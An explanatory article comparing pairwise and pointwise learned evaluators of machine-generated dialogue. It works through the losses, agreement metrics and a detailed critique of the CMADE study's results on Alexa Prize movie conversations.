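# Pairwise and pointwise learned evaluators of generated dialogue: when comparison beats absolute scoring

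## What are pairwise and pointwise evaluators of dialogue?

A learned evaluator of dialogue is a model that judges machine-generated conversation in place of a human. Developers use these evaluators to compare chatbots, find conversations that went badly, and choose between versions of a system, because paying people to read every output is slow and expensive. A pointwise evaluator judges one dialogue or reply at a time and gives it an absolute score or class, such as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A pairwise evaluator compares two dialogues or replies and picks the better one. The two kinds can differ considerably in how well they agree with human experts, even when they learn from the same data.

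### Why word overlap is not enough

Older automatic methods score a reply by its overlap with a reference, a reply that a person wrote for the same conversation. BLEU, the best known of them, counts the short word sequences the two share. This works tolerably in machine translation, where a sentence has a limited number of good translations, but a conversation can continue in far more ways. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply welcomes a film about Turing, and the machine's reply proposes doing something active instead. Both are fine, but they share no words, so the BLEU score is very low. Overlap also ignores the preceding conversation. If the first speaker had asked about good movies to watch, the machine's reply would make no sense, but its overlap with the reference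 would be the same.

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) compared such metrics with human judgement in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. They found a very weak correlation on Twitter conversations and none on technical chat about the Ubuntu operating system.

Lowe and colleagues proposed learning the judgement from people instead. Their model, ADEM, is an early pointwise regressor, which means it outputs a number on the rating scale. Crowdworkers rated the appropriateness of 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations from 1 to 5, with one rating per reply. The replies came from three automatic systems and some human writers, so their quality varied a lot. ADEM turns the conversation, the candidate reply and a reference reply into vectors. It then uses learned weights to measure how well the candidate matches each of the other two, and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights to reduce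 the squared difference between ADEM's score and the human rating.

On 616 held-out replies, ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.428 and a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with the human ratings (1 would be perfect, 0 no relation). The correlations for BLEU-2, which counts sequences of up to two words, were 0.051 and 0.120. Averaging the scores by system raised ADEM's Pearson correlation to 0.954, but there were only four systems. When Lowe and colleagues left one source of replies out of the training data, ADEM's Spearman correlation on that source's replies averaged only 0.145. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) later showed that reversing the word order of a text could confuse the model.

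Pointwise scoring is probably not to blame for most of ADEM's weaknesses. In *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, Zhao, Lala and Kawahara (2020) retested ADEM on 90 replies from a different corpus and got a Pearson correlation of 0.34 and a Spearman correlation of 0.36. Their own evaluator, also pointwise, reached 0.64 and 0.66 on the same replies. It uses RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and needs no reference reply.

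The evaluators in use in 2025 and 2026 are mainly LLM judges (large language models prompted to rate or compare outputs), reward models (evaluators whose scores developers use to train a language model or select among its outputs), and smaller purpose-built models such as MTDEval, which Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*. LLM judges have spread fastest. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found them in under 1% of text-generation papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an LLM judge against human evaluation. Despite its faults, BLEU is still the most often used automatic metric for dialogue.

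### Four places where comparison can enter

"Pairwise" can describe four separate choices, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- The human label. Annotators either rate each dialogue or pick the better of two.
- The training loss, the quantity that training makes small. It may depend on one output at a time or on the difference between two.
- The model's input, which may hold one dialogue or both.
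- The test measure. Researchers check the evaluator against human ratings or against human comparisons.

Published evaluators mix these. CMADE, from *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020), learns from users' ratings of an Alexa chatbot. Its training turns the ratings into pairs, but the model scores one dialogue at a time and is tested against experts' comparisons. *Learning to Compare for Better Training and Evaluation* (Zhou and Xu, 2020) puts both texts into BERT, another pretrained language model, which outputs a verdict on how they compare. This pair classifier can be trained without human labels. It learns that human writing is better than machine writing, and that text from a later stage of a system's training is usually better than text from an earlier one. MTDEval learns from comparisons labeled by five LLM judges rather than by people.

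| Evaluator | Label | Training loss | Input | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADEM | Human ratings | Squared error | One reply | Human ratings |
| CMADE | Human ratings, turned into pairs | Logistic loss on a score difference | One dialogue | Expert comparisons |
| BERT pair classifier | Automatic comparisons, with human ones optional | Cross-entropy over three verdicts | Two texts | Human preference |
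| MTDEval | Comparisons by LLM judges | Likelihood based on a score difference | One dialogue | Human ratings and comparisons |

A finding that "pairwise is better" could be about how people judge dialogues, how the evaluator is trained, its architecture, or how it is tested. For instance, the three BERT models that Liang and colleagues compared all learned from user ratings, scored one dialogue at a time, and were tested on the same expert comparisons. Comparing them therefore tests the choice of loss, not whether annotators should compare dialogues instead of rating them. Newer work also mixes pairwise and pointwise methods. *IRPM* (2026) trains an LLM judge on pairwise data to score one response at a time, partly because running a pairwise judge throughout reinforcement learning takes too much compute.

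### Pairwise training that still produces a score

CMADE follows RankNet, which Burges, Shaked and colleagues developed for a web search engine (*Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, 2005). RankNet trains on pairs of documents but gives each document a single real-number score, then sorts the documents by score. One reason for this design was speed. If a query returns 1,000 documents, a model that scores them individually runs 1,000 times, while a model that compares every pair runs 499,500 times.

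The link between scores and verdicts is essentially the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets

P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Writing each strength as the exponential of a score s, so that p = exp(s), turns this into

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

This is the logistic function of the score difference. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.73 when A is one point ahead. MTDEval uses the Thurstone model, which is similar but puts Gaussian noise on the quality difference instead of using the logistic function.

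The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point of a RankNet-style model is arbitrary. Swapping A and B turns a 73% chance into a 27% chance, as it should. The predictions must also be consistent with one another. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, the formula forces A to beat C with probability 0.69. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is impossible, because A's score would have to be both higher and lower than C's.

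A joint pair classifier, such as the one by Zhou and Xu, offers none of these guarantees. It takes both texts as one input and outputs "better", "worse" or "indistinguishable", with no score for either text. Its architecture allows cyclic preferences, and its output can change when the two texts swap places. However, it can detect features of the pair, such as a contradiction between the two replies, that two separate scores would miss. It also can't evaluate a single dialogue on its own, a limit that *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) notes for pairwise scoring in general. To rank whole systems, Zhou and Xu had to repeatedly draw two systems at random, compare a sample from each, and update the systems' skill ratings, as in chess, until the ranking stabilized.

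MTDEval's running times show that it is a pointwise evaluator. Tang and colleagues report that it takes 0.10 seconds to rate one dialogue and 0.19 seconds to compare two, about what one would expect of a model that compares dialogues by scoring each one separately.

### Three losses on the same two dialogues

Suppose a user gave dialogue A a rating of 5 and dialogue B a rating of 4. A classifier treats the five possible ratings as classes and outputs a probability for each. Its cross-entropy loss is −log of the probability it assigns to the correct class (natural logarithms throughout). A regressor outputs a score s, and its loss is the squared error (s − rating)². A RankNet-style model also outputs a score for each dialogue, but when A is rated higher than B, its loss is log(1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

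Suppose there are two sets of predictions. The "close" predictions are 4.4 for A and 4.5 for B, which are near the true ratings but in the wrong order. The "low" predictions are 3.5 for A and 2.5 for B, which are in the right order but each 1.5 points too low. The classifier's probabilities, given below, average out to exactly these scores.

| Predictions | Dialogue | Probability of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
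|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | A (rated 5) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Close | B (rated 4) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Low | A (rated 5) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Low | B (rated 4) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The losses come out like this:

| Loss | Close predictions | Low predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, A plus B | 0.693 + 1.204 = 1.897 | 1.609 + 2.303 = 3.912 |
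| Squared error, A plus B | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.50 |
| Logistic loss on the difference | 0.744 | 0.313 |

Both pointwise losses are much lower for the close predictions, even though these get the order wrong, while the logistic loss is lower for the low predictions. The example is contrived to show this difference, and a regressor that output exactly 5 and 4 would have zero squared error and also get the order right. Its logistic loss would be 0.313, the same as for the low predictions, because the gap is one point in both cases.

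The two pointwise losses also differ from each other. Cross-entropy does not depend on the order of the ratings. In the low predictions, dialogue B has a probability of 0.9 on wrong ratings. The loss would be 2.303 whether all of that probability were on 5, one step from the correct rating of 4, or on 1, three steps away. Squared error depends on distance, but it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be how people use the scale.

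### How to measure agreement with people

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator picks the item that the human judges picked. Guessing gives 50% if there are no ties. Including tied pairs can lower accuracy a lot. On the everyday conversations that Tang and colleagues collected, MTDEval's accuracy is 81.93% without tied pairs and 65.33% with them.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, corrected for chance. If they agree on a share p of the cases, and chance alone would produce agreement on a share c, then kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). With two equally common verdicts, c is 0.5, so an accuracy of 80% becomes a kappa of 0.6. The correction is larger when verdicts are lopsided. If the first dialogue wins 90% of the time, an evaluator that always picks the first is 90% accurate but has a kappa of 0. For ratings, weighted kappa counts small disagreements less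 than large ones. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of agents in multi-turn dialogue, reports that its LLM judge has a kappa of 0.68 with humans on whether a task succeeded and a weighted kappa of 0.53 on dialogue quality.

Pearson correlation measures how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks in place of values, so it depends only on order. The two measures can rank evaluators differently. On those same everyday conversations, GPT-4o has the higher Pearson correlation with human ratings (0.691 against 0.662 for MTDEval), while MTDEval has the higher Spearman correlation (0.523 against 0.440). Some work, such as *SKG-Eval* (2026), adds Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, tau is pairwise accuracy rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

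None of these correlations measures absolute error. Take five dialogues with human ratings from 1 to 5 and two made-up evaluators:

| | Scores for the dialogues rated 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman | Pearson | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator X | 10, 11, 13, 20, 40 | 100% | 1.0 | 0.87 | 15.8 |
| Evaluator Y | 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 2.8, 3.2 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

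Evaluator X ranks dialogues perfectly, even though its scores are far from the ratings. Evaluator Y has a small error because its scores stay near the middle of the scale, but it is not much better than chance at picking the better of two dialogues.

ADEM's output includes a milder case. For one Twitter exchange in the paper by Lowe and colleagues, people rated the four candidate replies 5, 4, 3 and 2. ADEM's scores put the replies in the same order, but it gave only 3.185 to the reply people rated 5 and 2.775 to the one they rated 4.

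Reward models usually produce scores on no particular scale. Most are trained with the logistic loss above, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the absolute value of such a reward has no probabilistic meaning of its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs, their calibration (whether their stated probabilities match how often each side wins) and the behaviour they produce downstream. A developer who only needs to choose between two replies doesn't need a fixed scale and can use evaluator X as it is. But a developer who wants an alert whenever a dialogue deserves less than a 2 would first need to use some rated dialogues to map X's scores back onto the rating scale, because X's lowest score is 10.

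## How well does each kind agree with experts on the same dialogues?

The study that introduced CMADE provides the clearest early evidence that a pairwise evaluator can agree better with experts than a pointwise one. Liang and colleagues compared three BERT models on the test pairs. The pairwise model picked the experts' choice in 73.0% of them, the regressor in 64.0% and the classifier in 58.1%.

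### The dialogues and their ratings

The dialogues come from the 2018 Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon's customers talk to chatbots built by university teams. All of them are with Gunrock, that year's winner. At the end of a dialogue, Gunrock asked users to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to it again.

Liang and colleagues removed dialogues with inappropriate content and kept 3,608 about movies, each exactly ten turns long. They chose movies because these dialogues were more coherent and varied than those on Gunrock's other topics. Longer dialogues would have exceeded the 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) that BERT can process at once. Keeping the chatbot, topic and length fixed also made the task harder, because an evaluator can't do well by learning that one chatbot is better than another or that people talk longer when they enjoy a dialogue.

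Users rated generously, with 44.0% of ratings at the maximum of 5, 18.4% at 4, 15.7% at 3, 11.2% at 2 and 10.7% at 1. Online reviews are often skewed in the same way. Two dialogues picked at random would therefore have the same rating about 28% of the time, usually a 5.

A 5 was also not very informative. An expert looked at 50 dialogues that users had rated 5 and gave 27 of them a 4 or lower. In one dialogue rated 5, the user named the Harry Potter series. Gunrock misheard, asked again, said it knew no movies by that name and moved on to superheroes. When it didn't catch the next answer either, the user said "stop i gotta go". Liang and colleagues also cite Amazon's finding that users who gave several dialogues the same rating still had a clear order of preference among them.

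### The experts' comparisons

Two researchers compared about 400 random pairs of dialogues. The lead expert had spent more than a year on an Alexa Prize team, focusing on user ratings. For each pair, they chose the dialogue that would have made them more likely to come back as a user, or answered that they could not tell. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83. Liang and colleagues dropped the "cannot tell" pairs, used 200 of the rest for development and kept 203 for the test.

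They also checked how often the experts preferred the dialogue with the lower user rating:

| Gap between the two user ratings | Experts preferred the lower-rated dialogue |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45.0% |
| 2 points | 38.3% |
| 3 points | 22.0% |
| 4 points | 15.7% |

When two dialogues' user ratings differed by one point, the ratings predicted the experts' choice only slightly better than chance. Even when one user gave a 5 and the other a 1, the experts preferred the dialogue rated 1 about one time in six.

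### Three models on 203 pairs

All three models take a dialogue as one long text, with markers between utterances and a learned tag on each token identifying the speaker. The classifier's most likely rating would often be the same for both dialogues in a pair, so Liang and colleagues used its average rating, weighted by probability. They trained the pairwise model on random pairs of dialogues, skipping pairs with equal user ratings. They did not train any of the three models on the experts' comparisons.

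| Model | Correct pairs out of 203 | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | about 118 | 58.1% | 0.161 |
| Regressor | about 130 | 64.0% | 0.280 |
| Pairwise | about 148 | 73.0% | 0.459 |

Across all gaps, the dialogue with the higher user rating was also the experts' choice in roughly two-thirds of the pairs. The regressor matched the experts about as often, and the pairwise model did so somewhat more often, even though it learned from these user ratings. This is possible because a user's mood can distort a single rating, but a model that learns from thousands of ratings can average out much of this noise.

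Still, a kappa of 0.459 is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and the pairwise model got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong. Liang and colleagues concluded that plain classification or regression may not be the best way to learn a dialogue evaluator, and pointed to similar complaints in age-estimation research.

### How solid is the nine-point lead?

With only 203 test pairs, the differences in accuracy are uncertain. If the accuracies are independent, the 95% interval for the pairwise model's lead over the regressor is roughly 0 to 18 points. Its lead over the classifier is clearer, at 15 points with an interval of about 6 to 24. The regressor's six-point lead over the classifier could easily be due to chance.

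The accuracies aren't independent, because all three models were tested on the same pairs. This probably makes the true intervals narrower. If the pairwise model and the regressor gave different verdicts on 50 pairs, an 18-pair lead would mean that the pairwise model was right on 34 of them and the regressor on 16, and the interval would shrink to roughly 2 to 15 points. Liang and colleagues don't report how often the models gave different verdicts. They also report only one accuracy per model, so we can't tell how much it would change if they repeated the training with a different random seed, and none of these intervals includes that uncertainty.

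The standard errors that Liang and colleagues report are too small. They give 0.048 for the regressor's kappa, but 203 pairs should give about 0.067. Their figures fit 406 judgements, so perhaps the calculation counted every pair twice, once in each order. The second count adds no information for a model that scores each dialogue separately, because swapping the dialogues only reverses its verdict.

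The paper also reports the classifier's accuracy inconsistently, as 0.53 in the text and 0.581 in the results table. The table is probably right, since a kappa of 0.161 is consistent with an accuracy of 0.581.

All in all, the pairwise loss probably did help on these dialogues, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

### Cleaning up the ratings

CMADE's best-known result is 89.2%. It reaches 73.0% without the three extra stages of training that are meant to deal with noise in the user ratings.

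**Stage 1** uses no ratings. For every real dialogue, Liang and colleagues made two fake ones by replacing either a user's utterance or one of Gunrock's with a random utterance from another dialogue. In one fake, the user names a Spider-Man film, and Gunrock responds with a remark about famous actors and an offer to talk about Scarlett Johansson. The model learns to score the real dialogue above the fake. To do this, it has to represent how well a dialogue flows, and the next two stages rely on that representation.

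**Stage 2** smooths the ratings by replacing each dialogue's rating with the average rating of the 50 dialogues closest to it in the model's representation. This assumes that dialogues with a similar flow give users a similar experience. The model then trains on pairs, with the dialogue that has the higher smoothed rating as the winner. Two dialogues that both got a 5 will usually have different smoothed ratings, so the model can now learn from such pairs too.

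The 3,608 dialogues form about 6.5 million pairs, and running BERT on each pair separately would be very slow. Liang and colleagues instead use a shortcut from LambdaRank, a successor to RankNet. BERT scores each dialogue once. The method then adds up the adjustments to that score from all the dialogue's pairs, upward for pairs it should win and downward for pairs it should lose. One backward pass per dialogue, weighted by this total, gives the same update as going through all the pairs.

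**Stage 3** looks for individual ratings that do harm. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the training dialogues. The winnings v(S) measure how well a subset S of them predicts the experts' choices on the 200 development pairs. The value of dialogue i is its average contribution:

s(i) = (1/N) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(N−1, |S|).

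The sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i, N is the number of training dialogues, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. Dividing by this number gives every subset size equal weight.

Calculating this directly would mean training BERT on every possible subset. Liang and colleagues instead used a simpler predictor, which rates a dialogue by averaging the user ratings of its 50 nearest neighbours in the training data. For each development pair, v(S) is the predicted rating of the dialogue the experts preferred minus that of the other. This version has an exact formula that takes less than five seconds to compute.

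A small example shows how the method finds a bad rating. Suppose three training dialogues, a, b and c, have user ratings of 1, 5 and 1, and the method uses only the single nearest neighbour. The experts preferred dialogue P to dialogue Q. P's neighbours, from nearest to farthest, are a, b, c, and Q's are c, a, b. With only b and c in the training data, P gets b's rating of 5 and Q gets c's rating of 1, so v, the difference, is 4. Adding a lowers P's predicted rating to 1 and v to 0. Adding a to any smaller subset leaves v unchanged, so a's Shapley value is about −1.33, while b and c get about 0.67 each. The method removes a because it has a low rating but closely resembles P, the dialogue the experts preferred.

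Liang, Zou and Yu's code, *dialog evaluation CMADE* (2020), keeps only dialogues with a positive value. The model then trains further on pairs of these, using their original ratings.

### Which stages helped?

Liang and colleagues also tested the model with some of the stages missing:

| Training | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise model, no extra stages | 73.0% | 0.459 |
| The same, plus the 200 expert pairs as training data | 74.9% | 0.499 |
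| Stage 1 only | 62.0% | 0.241 |
| Stage 2 only | 75.5% | 0.509 |
| Stage 3 only | 71.4% | 0.429 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 83.7% | 0.673 |
| Stages 1 and 3 | 78.8% | 0.628 |
| Stages 2 and 3 | 76.4% | 0.529 |
| All three (CMADE) | 89.2% | 0.787 |

The three stages added 16 points to the plain pairwise model, compared with the 9-point difference between the regressor and the pairwise model. The 16-point gain is also less likely to be due to chance. Again assuming independence, its 95% interval is about 9 to 24 points.

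After Stage 1 alone, the model had only learned to spot altered dialogues and had seen no ratings, yet it agreed with the experts almost as often as the regressor did. Stage 2 also depends on Stage 1. Smoothing alone added only 2.5 points to the plain pairwise model, but Stages 1 and 2 together added almost 11. This makes sense because averaging over a dialogue's neighbours only helps if the neighbours are similar.

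Some of the smaller differences don't mean much. Liang and colleagues take the fact that Stage 3 alone did worse than no cleaning as a sign that the Shapley method needs good representations. That may be true, but the gap is about three pairs out of 203. The row for Stages 1 and 3 also contains an error. An accuracy of 78.8% should give a kappa of about 0.58, but the reported kappa of 0.628 and its standard error both fit an accuracy of about 81%.

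The 89.2% depends on expert labels, because Stage 3 uses the 200 development pairs to decide which dialogues to remove. Without expert labels in training, the best result is 83.7%. Liang and colleagues argue that using the expert pairs this way is much more efficient than adding them to the training data, which brought the plain pairwise model only to 74.9%. But CMADE also had Stages 1 and 2, which the plain model lacked. Stage 3 alone reached 71.4%, slightly less than the plain model with the expert pairs added. A fairer test would have added the expert pairs to the training data of the model with Stages 1 and 2.

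A bigger gap is that every model in the table trained on cleaned-up data is pairwise. Liang and colleagues didn't try training a regressor to predict the smoothed ratings. It could start from the same Stage 1 representation, and could also train on the dialogues that remain after Stage 3. If the pairwise loss helps mainly because it is less sensitive to noisy ratings, its lead over regression might shrink once the ratings are clean. The lead might also stay the same.

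The closest thing to such a test is an analysis of the nearest-neighbour predictor, which is pointwise. Liang and colleagues removed training dialogues one at a time, starting with the lowest Shapley value, and the predictor's agreement with the experts rose before levelling off. Removing dialogues at random lowered agreement. So cleaning can help a pointwise predictor too. However, this predictor used representations from a model already trained on pairwise comparisons, so the analysis doesn't show how well a regressor would have done without pairwise training.

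### What the test leaves out

The pairwise model is trained for agreement on pairs, while the regressor is trained to get close to the rating. The regressor might well have predicted ratings better, but Liang and colleagues report no results on that task.

Dropping the "cannot tell" pairs probably made the test easier for every model, since the experts saw no clear winner in those pairs. It's unclear how many were dropped, because Liang and colleagues write that they sampled 400 pairs but later split 403 into the development and test sets. Agreement should be lower than in the test when the evaluator is run on all pairs of real dialogues.

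All the dialogues are ten-turn conversations about movies with one chatbot from 2018, so the result may not hold for other topics or for dialogues of very different lengths. We also can't tell from it whether the pairwise model would be better at comparing two different chatbots, a comparison developers often want to make.

### Are the experts right?

Liang and colleagues treat the experts' choices as correct and the users' ratings as noisy. The failed Harry Potter dialogue is good evidence for this. But Gunrock asked users whether they themselves would come back, which an outsider can only guess.

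Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, argue that only the person in the conversation can judge whether it succeeded, and that outsiders at best estimate the user's satisfaction from their own opinions. One of the two researchers rated 100 Alexa Prize dialogues, 20 for each level of user rating. The kappa between this expert and the users was only 0.13, and 0.22 after merging the ratings into low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5). The expert was also harsher, giving a 5 to just three dialogues. This is a small sample with a single expert, but Le, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation with a Causal Inference Model*, found a similarly weak relationship across 1,213 Alexa dialogues, where an expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.21 with the users' ratings.

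Outsiders don't always agree with each other, either. In *Online vs Offline* (2024), third-party raters judged dialogues with four chatbots. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, was between 0.05 and 0.11. Their ratings also didn't show some differences that appeared in the users' own evaluations. The two experts in the CMADE study agreed far more, with a kappa of 0.83, but the standard they shared could still differ from the users' standard.

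Whether expert or user ratings are the better standard depends on the purpose. Expert ratings are probably better for finding and fixing broken dialogues, because a user may politely give a failed dialogue a 5. User ratings are better for predicting whether people will come back. CMADE's results apply only to the first purpose. Liang and colleagues could also have tested the three models on held-out user ratings, but they don't report doing so.

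### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No known study has replicated the comparison between the three models. The code is public, but nothing in its description indicates that the dialogues or expert labels were released, and people outside the team would need both to repeat the original test.

CMADE is also missing from the main comparison of dialogue evaluators from that period, *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021). It is neither among the 23 metrics the paper tested on ten datasets nor among the 14 others it gave reasons for leaving out. A later evaluator, *FineD-Eval* (2022), also learns by ranking pairs of dialogues, but CMADE isn't among the four earlier works it credits for the idea.

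Other researchers have predicted Alexa Prize users' ratings, but with pointwise models only:

- *Conversational AI* (2018) describes Amazon's own model, which learned from 60,000 dialogues. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.352 with the users' ratings.
- *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (2021) covers a chatbot called Athena. The best model explained 13.5% of the variance in its ratings.
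- Le and colleagues had 128,000 dialogues with user ratings, about 35 times as many as the CMADE study. A transformer that read the raw text reached a correlation of only 0.22, and their best model reached 0.34.
- Ferreira, Semedo and Magalhães (2023), in *Rating Prediction in Conversational Task Assistants with Behavioral and Conversational-Flow Features*, studied an assistant for cooking and home repairs. BERT could tell ratings of 4 or 5 from lower ones with 69.0% accuracy, where always guessing "high" would have given about 54%.

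These results are consistent with the poor performance of the classifier and regressor in the CMADE study, but they don't show that the pointwise loss was the cause, because noise in the ratings limits any model. When Ferreira and colleagues examined 50 errors by their best model, they found 7 bad dialogues with high ratings and 12 dialogues with low ratings even though the assistant had answered every request correctly. This noise largely cancels out when ratings are averaged. The best model in the study by Le and colleagues had a correlation of 0.34 with the ratings of individual dialogues, but 0.68 with their seven-day average. A developer can therefore use such ratings to track a chatbot's overall quality, even if they are a poor guide to any one dialogue.

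*HERALD* (Liang, Liang and Yu, 2021) shares two researchers with CMADE and is the nearest thing to a reuse of it. It trained a classifier to detect when a user is losing interest. The researchers had no user ratings, so they labeled the training data with simple rules, such as counting a request to change the subject as a sign of boredom. They then calculated each turn's Shapley value and flipped the label if the value was negative, instead of removing the turn. The dialogues were again movie conversations with Gunrock, but came from a lab study. Two experts labeled the test data, and the classifier reached 86% accuracy on these dialogues and on a second, text-based collection. It judges one turn at a time, so the Shapley method can evidently be used without a pairwise loss.

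## Why can a model trained to predict ratings rank dialogues poorly?

A model can predict ratings fairly closely and still put dialogues in the wrong order, because its training rewards closeness to the ratings, not correct order. All three BERT models in the CMADE study learned from the same ratings. Apart from chance, the differences between them must come from the loss and the choices that come with it, such as which pairs of dialogues the pairwise model is trained on.

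### A low loss without any ranking

Gunrock's users gave 386 dialogues a 1, 404 a 2, 566 a 3, 664 a 4 and 1,588 a 5. With ratings this skewed, a model can do respectably without reading the dialogues at all:

| Output for every dialogue | Result |
|---|---|
| A rating of 5 | Right 44.0% of the time |
| The overall share of each rating, as probabilities | Cross-entropy of 1.45, against 1.61 for five equal probabilities |
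| The mean rating, 3.74 | Squared error of 1.94, against 2.48 for always answering 3 |
| Any constant score, in a pairwise model | Logistic loss of 0.693 per pair, the same as a coin flip |

The classifier and the regressor lower their loss by learning how generously Gunrock's users rate dialogues overall, even though this doesn't help rank one dialogue above another. Learning this doesn't lower the pairwise model's loss.

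Once a regressor has learned to predict the mean rating, it can reduce its error further only by telling dialogues apart, and that reduction is small. Even a correlation of 0.34 with users' ratings, the best that Le and colleagues reached, would lower the squared error on Gunrock's ratings only from 1.94 to about 1.72.

### What the pointwise losses reward

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the ratings, so the classifier has to learn to recognize dialogues rated 1 from only 386 examples, without any help from those rated 2. Liang and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the raw ratings underfit, failing to learn even the patterns in its training data. With enough dialogues, though, the classifier would learn the true probability of each rating. The average rating implied by those probabilities is what a regressor tries to predict, so the two would rank dialogues identically.

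A regressor estimates the mean rating of similar dialogues, which depends on the spacing between the rating values. Suppose a steady kind of dialogue always gets a 4, while a divisive kind gets a 5 from 60% of users and a 1 from the other 40%. The means are 4 and 3.4, so the regressor ranks the steady kind first. If the top rating were numbered 7 instead of 5, the divisive kind would have a mean of 4.6 and rank first, even though users' opinions hadn't changed. A pairwise loss uses only which dialogue wins each comparison. The divisive kind wins 60% of the time, so a model trained with this loss ranks it first under either numbering.

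The pairwise model's ranking is better if users gave the 1s carelessly, because it depends little on how low those ratings are, but the regressor's ranking is better if the dialogues really broke down.

Low ratings strongly influence a regressor trained on Gunrock's data. Dialogues rated 1 are 10.7% of the total but contribute 41% of the squared error around the mean. If the model predicts 4.5, the gradient of the squared error, which determines how strongly training adjusts the prediction, is seven times as large for a user rating of 1 as for a rating of 4. Burges and colleagues expected RankNet's loss to be more robust to noisy labels than a quadratic loss because it grows only linearly when the model is badly wrong.

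Models trained with squared error also tend to predict ratings close to the mean when the text gives little information about the rating, because those predictions have a lower expected error than extreme ones. This clustering doesn't by itself hurt the ranking. Scores of 3.70, 3.74 and 3.78 put three dialogues in the same order as scores of 1, 3 and 5.

### How the pairwise loss moves the scores

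Take a pair in which dialogue i has a higher rating than dialogue j, and let P(i,j) be the model's probability that i wins. The loss is

C = log(1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))).

Its derivatives with respect to the two scores are

∂C/∂s(i) = −exp(−(s(i) − s(j))) / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))) = −(1 − P(i,j)),

∂C/∂s(j) = 1 − P(i,j).

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises i's score and lowers j's by equal amounts. The size of the gradient for each score is the probability that the model gave to j, the wrong dialogue. It is 0.5 when the model scores both dialogues equally, 0.05 when it gives i a probability of 95%, and never more than 1.

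To change a model weight w, we need to know how w affects both scores. The chain rule gives

∂C/∂w = −(1 − P(i,j)) × (∂s(i)/∂w − ∂s(j)/∂w).

Adding this up over all pairs and collecting the terms that belong to each dialogue gives

∂L/∂w = Σ λ(i) × ∂s(i)/∂w,

λ(i) = Σ (1 − P(j,i)) over the pairs i should lose − Σ (1 − P(i,j)) over the pairs i should win.

Each λ depends only on the scores, so CMADE's shortcut needs just one backward pass for each of the N dialogues. Gunrock's 3,608 dialogues form 4.7 million pairs whose ratings differ, and processing these pairs one at a time would take 9.4 million backward passes instead of 3,608. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, reports that this shortcut reduced RankNet's training time from nearly quadratic to nearly linear in the number of documents per query.

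The formula for λ in the CMADE paper has a sign error, presumably a misprint, in the exponent of one of its two sums. As printed, the formula would push down the score of a dialogue that should lose most strongly when that score is already far below the winner's.

Suppose dialogues A, B and C have ratings of 5, 4 and 1, and the model scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. A should win both its pairs, so it gets a total upward push of 1.049. B gets a downward push of 0.574 from its pair with A and an upward push of 0.401 from its pair with C, for a net downward push of 0.173. C gets a downward push of 0.876. The pushes always sum to zero, so the loss doesn't push all the scores up or down together.

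Sun, Shen and Ton note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that ignoring the level of the ratings does no harm when picking out good responses. But it probably helped little on Gunrock's dialogues, where the level is a single number that a regressor can learn easily. It should help more in web search, where some queries have many good results and others have none.

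The pairwise loss also fits CMADE's test better because, as Burges explains, it smoothly approximates the number of wrongly ordered pairs.

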